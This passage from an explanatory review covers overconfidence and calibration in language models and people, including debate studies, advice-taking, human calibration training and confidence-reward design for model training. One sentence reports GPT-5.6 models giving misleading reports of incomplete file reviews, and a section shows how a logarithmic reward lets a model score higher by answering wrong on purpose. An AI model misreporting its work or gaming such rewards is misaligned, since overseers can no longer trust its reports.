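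Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their finding with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user believes. They argue that if sycophancy dominated, the models should have been more confident in the user's answers. But the user's message presented "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" with no indication that the user believed the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user disagrees.

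### Two debaters who both expect to win

One side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100 percent and average 50, which gives a simple standard for judging the models' confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue policy motions over three rounds. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models, and 60 more for each of three variations in which a model debated a copy of itself.

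| Debate | After opening (%) | After rebuttal (%) | After closing (%) | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, estimates made public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Identical copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

By the end of their debates, models facing different opponents were overconfident by 33 points on average. This figure doesn't depend on who judges the debates, because the average chance of winning is always 50 percent. Telling the models this removed their initial overconfidence, but their confidence still rose by seven points during the debates.

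Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to have at least a 75 percent chance of winning. The two estimates can't both be correct for the same debate, but two sensible debaters could each give 75 percent if they had seen different evidence. These debaters had seen different evidence, because each gave its estimate after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. A debater who didn't allow for the opponent's reply would grow more confident after every speech. Sensible debaters wouldn't both give 75 percent in most debates, though, and their estimates would still average 50 percent.

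Prasad and Nguyen compare the models' opening estimates with those of human college debaters in an earlier study, who gave themselves a 65 percent chance of winning on average. The human estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for models facing different opponents. The models were also instructed to argue for one side, so their estimates may have been part of the performance.

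### Keeping an answer and giving way

In ordinary use, chatbots can stick to an answer and then abandon it as soon as someone objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated two causes of this behavior. Its main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and set its accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

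The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Experiments on people can't hide the first answer this way, because people remember what they said. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the first one was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85 and 39 percent. When the first answer was shown without any advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 21 points too high.

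Simple copying doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Gemma had to pick the even one of two numbers, a task it always got right. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers. It was evidently still using the question, but about a quarter of the time it kept an obviously wrong answer because the conversation showed that answer as its own.

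To judge the response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after the adviser disagrees should be

new confidence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If p is 80 percent and a is 70 percent, the model's confidence should drop 17 points to 63 percent, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.6 times the correct amount on average. In this example, a drop that large would leave its confidence at 37 percent, and it would switch answers. When the advice agreed with its first answer, its confidence changed by almost exactly the right amount.

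The rule also shows when to switch. The new confidence falls below 50 percent exactly when p is less than a, so a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it was. Gemma's actual switching points were much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy (%) | Should switch when confidence is below (%) | Usually switched when confidence was below (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 77 |
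| 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

On two-option questions, Gemma usually followed an adviser who was right only half the time, which is no better than chance, unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77 percent.

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence, and disagreement lowered it too much. When both applied, as in a normal chat, the errors partly cancelled, leaving its confidence about nine points too high. Both effects also appeared in GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model. People also favor their own answers, but unlike Gemma, Yaniv's students gave disagreeing advice too little weight.

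Later work suggests that what a user says matters more than the fact that she objects. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested follow-up messages that asked a small open model to answer again, agreed with it, told it that it was wrong, or supplied another answer. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also turned many correct answers into errors, so the model wasn't simply recognising correct answers. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made the model less likely to keep its correct answers and fixed almost none of its wrong ones.

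Tran studied 81 wrong answers that the model Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked again. The model corrected two of them after further requests and none in a fresh conversation, but it corrected between 75 and 95 percent when given the correct answer. When it could decline to answer, it declined on 94 percent of these questions, but also on 62 percent of the questions it had been getting right.

Models may follow advice even when they have the information to reject it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models find their way across maps. Even when the models could see the full map and all the rewards, misleading advice lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no advice.

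More capable models seem better at keeping their position when others disagree, at least on moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), they kept their initial position when two of three other voices opposed it, and gave way only when all three did. Less capable models shifted a little more with each additional opponent. Calling a position "your" view strongly influenced older models but had much less effect on newer ones, so newer models may also be less attached to their own answers.

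*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models were easier to persuade when asked to state their confidence during the conversation, whereas earlier psychological research had found that asking people to do this makes them harder to persuade. The models' confidence fell gradually before they changed their answers, so a drop could serve as a warning. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording an agent's claims and confidence before the agent reads the user's reply, so that the reply can't alter the agent's view of the earlier evidence.

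### When an assistant should override its user

An assistant's confidence can be right on average and still be too high in disputes. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 percent of two-option questions and its user on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Of all questions, this is the assistant on 18 percent and the user on 8 percent. The assistant is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disputes, or 69 percent. If it still states 90 percent confidence, it is overconfident by 21 points.

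Difficulty can make the problem worse. The following invented figures describe an assistant that is overconfident in hard disputes and underconfident in easy ones. The two parties' chances of being right don't have to add up to 100%, because sometimes both are wrong.

| | Hard disputes | Easy disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's stated chance of being right | 65% | 45% |
| Chance it gives the user | At most 35% | 50% |
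| How often the assistant is right | 40% | 60% |
| How often the user is right | 50% | 35% |
| What its confidence favours | Override | Defer |
| What the record favours | Defer | Override |

An assistant that follows its confidence makes the wrong choice both times. Over 100 disputes of each kind, the results would be:

| Policy | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Follow stated confidence | 40 + 35 = 75 |
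| Always defer to the user | 50 + 35 = 85 |
| Always override the user | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Defer when hard, override when easy | 50 + 60 = 110 |

This assistant would do better to ignore its confidence than to use it. Yet its confidence averages 55 percent and its accuracy 50, so a test that combined all the disputes would show only five points of overconfidence. Subtracting those five points changes neither decision. Presenting its answers as the user's might lower its confidence by 16 points, to 49 percent in the hard disputes and 29 percent in the easy ones, but it would still override in the hard disputes and defer in the easy ones.

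This is more extreme than the usual hard-easy effect, in which confidence rises with accuracy but too slowly. Suppose an assistant gave its own answer a 50 percent chance of being right in hard disputes and 52 percent in easy ones, and always gave the user's answer 45 percent. It would override the user every time, which would be a mistake only in the hard disputes. To also make the mistake of deferring in easy disputes, an assistant has to overrate itself relative to the user in hard disputes and underrate itself in easy ones.

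Moore and Healy's students made the opposite mistake, rating themselves below others on hard quizzes and above them on easy ones. An assistant with those errors would defer to the user in hard disputes and override the user in easy ones, which is the right policy in this example. So whether an assistant's overconfidence does harm depends on how it judges the user as well as itself.

The same comparison applies to a user deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this decision and finds that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the user and can hurt when the user is more accurate. If they are equally accurate, the user does best by favoring neither the AI's answer nor their own.

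### How a model's answers affect its users

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested what people do with a model's answers. Participants answered a yes-or-no question and gave their confidence. Some then saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer and the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their answer and confidence.

Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence, about four points at the start, increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

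Almost all of the effect came from people whose confidence had been below average. When they were given only the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they were also given the model's confidence, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. People who had been more confident gained no accuracy, and their overconfidence did not change. Similarly, Yaniv's less knowledgeable students gave advice more weight.

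When a model was less confident, between 80 and 90 percent, its answer made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues point out that overconfidence can be harmful if people commit money or effort in proportion to how sure they are. The harm could then outweigh the benefit of any added accuracy.

Most chatbots give no confidence figure, so users have to judge from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, people were clearly overconfident in the models. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people's judgments reached only 0.59 to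 0.60. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 percent right, and people used to more reliable answers might reasonably have expected a higher score.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Wording also affected their confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own probability. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than it did with the usual explanations.

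However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct a model. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

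## Training with feedback and scores

Psychologists have long tried to correct overconfidence by showing people their own results. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported one of the most intensive attempts. In their first experiment, people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave a probability for every answer. After each session they received a graph of their calibration and several scores, including their Brier score, and discussed these with the researchers for five to ten minutes. The researchers never told them which answers were right, so they could learn only about their confidence from the feedback.

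Participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related probability tasks but not to two others. According to Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, the sample consisted of only 12 people, all acquaintances of the experimenters.

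### Lower confidence, but no better sense of difficulty

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the people they had trained, three months to a year after the training ended. They gave them the same 500-question test as the untrained people and the experts in the study of the hard-easy effect. The training still had an effect. Trained people claimed certainty for 10 percent of their answers and got 96 percent of those right, while untrained people claimed certainty for 22 percent and got 85 percent of those right. On average, the trained group was three points underconfident and the untrained group was six points overconfident.

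However, the trained group's confidence moved only 0.30 times as much as their accuracy between hard and easy questions. For untrained people the figure was 0.37, and the difference wasn't significant. Training had lowered people's confidence without making it follow difficulty any better. As a result, the point where confidence equals accuracy was about 63 percent correct for the trained group, compared with 78 percent for the untrained one. If both relationships are straight lines, these figures imply the following overconfidence scores:

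| Accuracy on the test (%) | Untrained people | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +11 | +2 |
| 70 | +5 | −5 |
| 80 | −1 | −12 |
| 90 | −8 | −19 |

The untrained group would be better calibrated on tests where people get more than about 70 percent right. The trained group got about two thirds of the questions right at the end of training and again on the retest. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves suggested that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test of the right difficulty.

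Three years later, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, warned that learning about their overconfidence on a hard task might make people more underconfident on an easy one. They suspected that feedback worked mainly as a hint to give lower numbers. To avoid such hints, they had 175 people sort 50 questions into piles by how sure they felt, and only then assign a probability to each pile. The sorting didn't help, and people remained about 12 points overconfident. About a fifth of the answers they called certain were wrong.

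*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) supports the warning. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course included repeated tests with feedback, and taught the analysts to check each probability against a bet. An analyst who says she is 80 percent sure imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if her answer is right and a wheel that gives her an 80 percent chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, her stated confidence is too high.

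The tests before and after the course asked about city populations. In one half, analysts gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure, and in the other they judged whether one city was larger than another. The study's averages and test statistics imply that the ranges contained the true figure about 38 percent of the time before the course and about 74 percent after it. On the two-choice questions, the analysts were already underconfident by about 10 percentage points before the course, and the course increased the gap to about 14. Their average confidence fell from about 70 percent to 62 percent, although they still got 76 percent of the answers right.

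Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring what they knew. The course would have looked highly effective if the study had tested only ranges, and harmful if it had tested only two-choice questions. The study had no comparison group, so practice on the first test may account for some of the change. Analysts who improved most on one task didn't tend to improve on the other, which is evidence against a general skill. It also doesn't suggest that each analyst lowered their confidence equally on both tasks, because then those who lowered it most on one would have done so on the other. With only 20 questions of each kind, chance could hide a weak relationship.

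### Teaching the subject makes people surer

Training can give people feedback on their confidence, or it can teach them the subject so that they get more answers right and have better grounds for doubt. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared the two using art history. In the study, 84 students saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group attended a lecture on the styles of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. In the table, a higher discrimination score is better.

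| Slides | Group | Correct (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Calibration feedback | 56 → 58 | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Hard | Lecture | 57 → 71 | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Hard | Neither | 58 → 60 | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Easy | Calibration feedback | 73 → 75 | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Easy | Lecture | 74 → 81 | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Easy | Neither | 75 → 79 | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

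Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Its benefit was less certain on the easy slides, where the group with no training improved by almost half as much. Students who had received feedback mostly stayed between 30 and 70 percent and rarely used 0 or 100, so they seem to have followed the advice they got. The lecture improved discrimination, most clearly on the hard slides, but it didn't reduce overconfidence and nearly tripled it on the easy ones.

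The lecture's effect on confidence was also insensitive to difficulty. The lecture raised accuracy by 14 points on the hard slides and 7 on the easy ones, but it raised confidence by 14 or 15 points on both. The students evidently knew they had learned something. Stone and Opel call the similar increases in confidence reasonable, since nobody had told the students how much they had improved.

Explaining discrimination to people and scoring them on it doesn't seem to improve it either. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people predicted football games in four sessions, making 55 forecasts in each. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mostly because they became less overconfident, but those who received feedback on their discrimination didn't improve on any measure. A forecaster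 can learn from a low discrimination score that she isn't separating likely wins from unlikely ones, but she can't learn anything from it about the teams.

### When feedback fails

The simplest feedback is telling people after each question whether they were right, as happens in ordinary life. Pulford and Colman tested this with 150 students, who each answered 20 hard, medium or easy trivia questions, and found no significant effect on overconfidence. The students were 7.5 points overconfident on the hard questions, where they got 21 percent right, and between 9 and 12 points underconfident on the medium and easy ones. On the hard questions, calibration improved towards the end of the test whether or not students were told the answers, perhaps because they could tell how badly they were doing.

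Twenty questions may be too few to learn from, but calibration also didn't improve in a 1988 study by Gordon Sharp and colleagues, which gave people a more detailed statistical breakdown of their results every week for four weeks. Their discrimination scores rose, but Stone and Opel doubt that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants could leave questions unanswered, and using a wider variety of probabilities can raise the score without any real improvement.

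In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) gave people a hard visual task, judging small differences on a screen. Telling them after each trial whether they were right improved their discrimination but not their calibration. Feedback on single answers can therefore teach people which cues to trust, as a lecture can.

Feedback can also raise or lower confidence. In a 1987 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In a later vocabulary study, feedback increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing well. Stone and Opel propose that feedback helps when it gives people an accurate picture of their performance.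 Results on five deceptively hard questions give an inaccurate picture if the next test is easier.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested training on a larger scale by randomly assigning its volunteers to a short course or no course. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported the first two years in 2014, and Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed all four years in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The course took at most an hour. It covered calibration, common biases and forecasting methods, such as averaging independent estimates and starting from how often similar events have happened.

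| Year | Brier score without training | With training | Improvement reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10 to 11 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7 |

(These scores run from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as Brier scores elsewhere in this text. In the first year there were two versions of the course, which did about equally well.)

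After adjusting for question difficulty, the difference between the groups was about 0.5 standard deviations in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two. That is a good result for an hour-long course, especially since the effect lasted through nine-month tournaments and held for questions that the course's designers couldn't have anticipated.

A better Brier score can come from better calibration, better discrimination or both. Chang and colleagues cite two analyses of the tournament as evidence that training improved both and reduced overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) is one of them. The course taught people how to produce forecasts and how to express confidence, so it combined the two kinds of help that Stone and Opel had separated.

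Part of the training's benefit may have come from extra effort. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained forecasters made 1.9, and people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. Chang and colleagues found statistical support for this explanation in two of the four years. Of the principles taught in the course, comparing an event with similar past events was associated with the most accurate forecasts. But forecasters chose which principles to mention, and may have mentioned this one more often when a question was easy.

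Experience alone didn't improve scores the way the course did. Volunteers could see their Brier scores and rankings, but in the second year, untrained returning volunteers scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. One reason may be that forecasters can't tell from a bad Brier score whether to be less confident, look for better evidence or choose easier questions.

### How ordinary training makes models too sure

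Language models also get feedback after they have learned to predict text. To turn a base model into an assistant, companies show it examples of good answers and then reward the answers that people, or a model trained on people's ratings, prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this training on the four-option MMLU exam questions, using token probabilities:

| Version | Correct (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score |
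|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 6.2 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned | 71.8 | 19.3 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, in chat format | 72.9 | 22.0 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format, which labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, added another 2.7 points of ECE. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model.

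These ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. The four probabilities add up to about 100 percent and exactly one option is right, so they can't be too high on average. The error comes from putting too much probability on the favourite and too little on the rest.

A reward for being right is enough to cause this. Training usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. For two possible answers A and B, the best new odds are then

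new odds of A = old odds of A × exp[(reward for A − reward for B) ÷ β]

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and that the base model gives them those probabilities. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing, A earns 0.6 on average and B 0.4. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability from 60 to 92 percent. The model now samples a right answer 58 percent of the time instead of 52. But A is still right only 60 percent of the time, so the model's probability for it is 32 points too high.

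*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise measures accuracy but isn't a proper scoring rule, so one should expect a model trained with it to be overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that such a reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

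Human ratings can make the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that the models companies use to score answers often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If "The capital is Canberra" scores higher than "I think the capital is Canberra", training will make the first wording more common, however uncertain the model was. The same applies to a wrong answer, such as "The capital is Sydney". This would mainly affect a model's tone and stated confidence, while the reward for accuracy directly affects its token probabilities.

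Comparing base and instruction-tuned models can't show which mechanism made calibration worse, because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training. The result resembles that of the art history lecture, after which students were right more often but their confidence rose even more. However, the students had no information about how much they had improved, whereas the model's training rewards extreme probabilities.

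### Paying for honest confidence

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward might fix it. In a method by Damani and colleagues at MIT (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence figure q between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model then earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty.

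| Answer | Stated confidence (%) | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 1 | 0.9975 |
| Right | 30 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 95 | 0 | −0.9025 |

The ordinary reward penalizes a confident error no more than a hedged one. With the Brier term, the penalty for the confident error is ten times as large as for the hedged one. A model can't avoid penalties by hedging every answer, because it loses almost half a point when it hedges a right one.

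It might seem that the model could do well by giving bad answers and honestly calling them bad. Since honesty minimises the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an answer with a true chance p of being right simplifies to

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model reports the true probability that its answer is right, and the first grows with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report that probability.

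This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the penalty is logarithmic, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. A deliberate error scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes this loophole to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

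*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same reward by thinking about users, who tolerate different amounts of risk. In a simple version of the argument, a user with threshold t wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The model earns c − t for answering her and nothing for staying silent. If it answers everyone whose threshold is below its confidence q, and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average reward is

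∫ from 0 to q of (c − t) dt = qc − q² ÷ 2

Doubling this gives 2qc − q², which equals Damani and colleagues' reward whether c is 0 or 1. Using the Brier term therefore amounts to assuming that every level of risk tolerance is equally common. That assumption may not suit medicine, where most users might want an answer only when the model's confidence is above 95 percent. Honest reports would still earn the highest expected reward there, but the penalty would be small for a model that reports 99 percent when its true chance of being right is 95 percent.

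*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025) rewards stated confidence by the logarithmic score. The loophole disappears if training changes only the confidence figure, not the answer. *ConfTuner* (Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected penalty directly instead of using trial and error. It multiplies the model's probability of writing each possible confidence figure by the Brier penalty that figure would earn, then adds up the results. If a model is 70 percent likely to write "90" and 30 percent likely to write "50" after a wrong answer, its penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.64. Training then shifts probability from "90" to "50".

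Work from autumn 2026 extends the reward to other signals. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, in addition to the figure it attaches to the final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open-source method that trains the probabilities themselves. The model picks one of several options at random according to its own probabilities and earns

reward = c − (its probability for the chosen option)

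A right answer given 90 percent probability gets a reward of 0.1, and a wrong one gets −0.9. If such answers are right 90 percent of the time, the average reward is zero and training leaves the probability unchanged. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, the average reward is −0.3 and training lowers the probability. On average, training moves the probabilities in exactly the direction that reduces the Brier score. Simpler training is enough when the right answer is known, but this method is useful when a system sees only the result of its own action. For example, a system that sends a message to the wrong department finds out that this department was wrong but not which one was right.

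### Better judgment or just lower numbers

Damani and colleagues reported that their training improved calibration on both the kinds of task used in training and unfamiliar ones, with no loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Stangel and colleagues reported that calibration also improved on new tasks without further training. The benefits of training seem to extend to more tasks in models than in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants, who did not improve on two of their other tasks.

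But better calibration on a new task doesn't have to mean better judgment. Imagine a model that says 95 percent about everything, and train it on questions that it gets right half the time. It could eliminate its average error just by saying 50 percent about everything. On three new tasks, this would have the following effect:

| Accuracy on the new task (%) | ECE when always saying 95% | ECE when always saying 50% |
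|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60 | 15 |
| 65 | 30 | 15 |
| 90 | 5 | 40 |
| Average | 32 | 23 |

A general reduction in confidence can improve a model's average calibration even if the model has learned nothing about which answers to doubt. Because most models are overconfident on hard tests, almost any such reduction will seem to transfer to new tasks if those tasks are also hard. Kelly and Mandel discovered this problem with their analysts' course only because one of their tests happened to be easy. The equivalent test for a model would be to train it on hard questions and then check whether it becomes underconfident on easy ones.

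Models do get a higher Brier reward if they learn more than this. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90 percent chance of being right and the other half a 50 percent chance.

| Stated confidence | Average reward | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent on all | 0.43 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 70 percent on all | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90 percent on half, 50 percent on half | 0.53 | 0 | 0.74 |

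Lowering every confidence figure to 70 percent achieves about 60 percent of the possible gain and all of the improvement in ECE. To achieve the rest, the model must assign higher confidence to its good answers than to its doubtful ones. A study would need to report AUROC as well as ECE, preferably on the unfamiliar tasks, to distinguish between the last two rows.

Models may benefit more than people from feedback on their confidence. Calibration feedback didn't help Stone and Opel's students tell their good answers from bad ones, possibly because they had no further information to draw on. Models sometimes have such information, because agreement among their repeated answers or their internal activity can reveal errors that their stated confidence misses. A reward for accurate confidence could teach a model to use this information when it states its confidence, without teaching it anything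 new about the subject.

Training may still not change behaviour that the reward doesn't score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, usually gave misleading reports of incomplete file reviews even though the company had begun rewarding models for admitting failure. A model that has learned to write "60 percent" after a doubtful answer may still write confident reports, because nobody asks it for a number in them.

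## Looking for reasons the answer could be wrong

A person can learn from calibration feedback that she is generally too sure, but not which of her answers to doubt. Another remedy is to look for reasons each answer could be wrong before stating her confidence in it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the original experiments.

### Writing down reasons for and against

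In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten in the usual way. Before answering ten others, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

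The table compares each group's results without and with the writing. Calibration error is the term from Murphy's formula, and lower is better.

| What people wrote | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason they could find | 62.9 → 66.9 | 72.0 → 69.7 | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 62.4 → 62.2 | 72.2 → 71.6 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
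| One reason against it | 63.8 → 65.3 | 71.3 → 70.4 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5 → 64.6 | 71.2 → 70.3 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing down every reason removed more than two thirds of the overconfidence, without any feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's eleven training sessions had cut overconfidence by about as much on questions of similar difficulty, from 6.3 points to 2.0.

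The second experiment is less convincing than its reputation suggests. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only reasons against the answer help, because calibration error fell significantly only among people who wrote a reason against their answer. But mean confidence fell by less than one point in all three groups. In the group that wrote a reason against, the drop in overconfidence wasn't significant and came mostly from a small rise in accuracy. If reasons against help, people who wrote one reason of each kind should also have benefited, but their improvement wasn't significant. Their reasons against were often just reservations about the reason they had given in favour.

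People also found the task hard. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it, so the researchers had to exclude them.

### Searching for support

In Koriat and colleagues' theory of overconfidence, people first search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence to decide how sure they are. They give too much weight to supporting evidence at both stages. Over ten questions, participants in the first experiment wrote an average of 18.3 reasons for an option and 13.4 reasons against one.

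The strength ratings give clearer evidence. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it and zero with the strength of the first reason for the other option. People who had just written a strong objection to their answer were about as sure of it as people whose objection was weak.

It is then puzzling that writing objections helps at all. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise lowers people's confidence in general, but that they still decide which answers to trust most by looking at the supporting reasons. Fischhoff and colleagues later suggested, more simply, that people may take a request for contrary reasons as a hint to give lower confidence ratings. Under either explanation, writing objections could make people underconfident on easy questions, as calibration training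 did. The original experiments can't show whether this happens, because participants got only about 64 percent of the questions right.

### Judging each option separately

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite two examples, Fischhoff and MacGregor in 1982 and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka in 1992. Sieck and his colleagues suggest that people don't store knowledge as lists of reasons for and against, so having to list reasons disrupts their memory. Reasons against a favoured answer are especially hard to recall, and the difficulty can make people more confident in that answer.

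One theory is that people quickly notice which option seems more familiar, then look for an explanation of why it is true and barely consider the other option. If so, people should become less overconfident when they have to judge each option as though it were the only one.

Sieck and colleagues tested this with 184 students and 30 questions about personal finance. One question asked which kind of car insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident you caused. The right answer is collision insurance. Some students saw this answer next to liability insurance, and others saw it next to comprehensive insurance. In an earlier survey, 35 percent of high-school students had chosen liability insurance and only 10.5 percent had chosen comprehensive.

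Some students stated their confidence in the usual way. Others saw one option at a time and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers then combined the two ratings:

confidence in A = rating of A ÷ (rating of A + rating of B)

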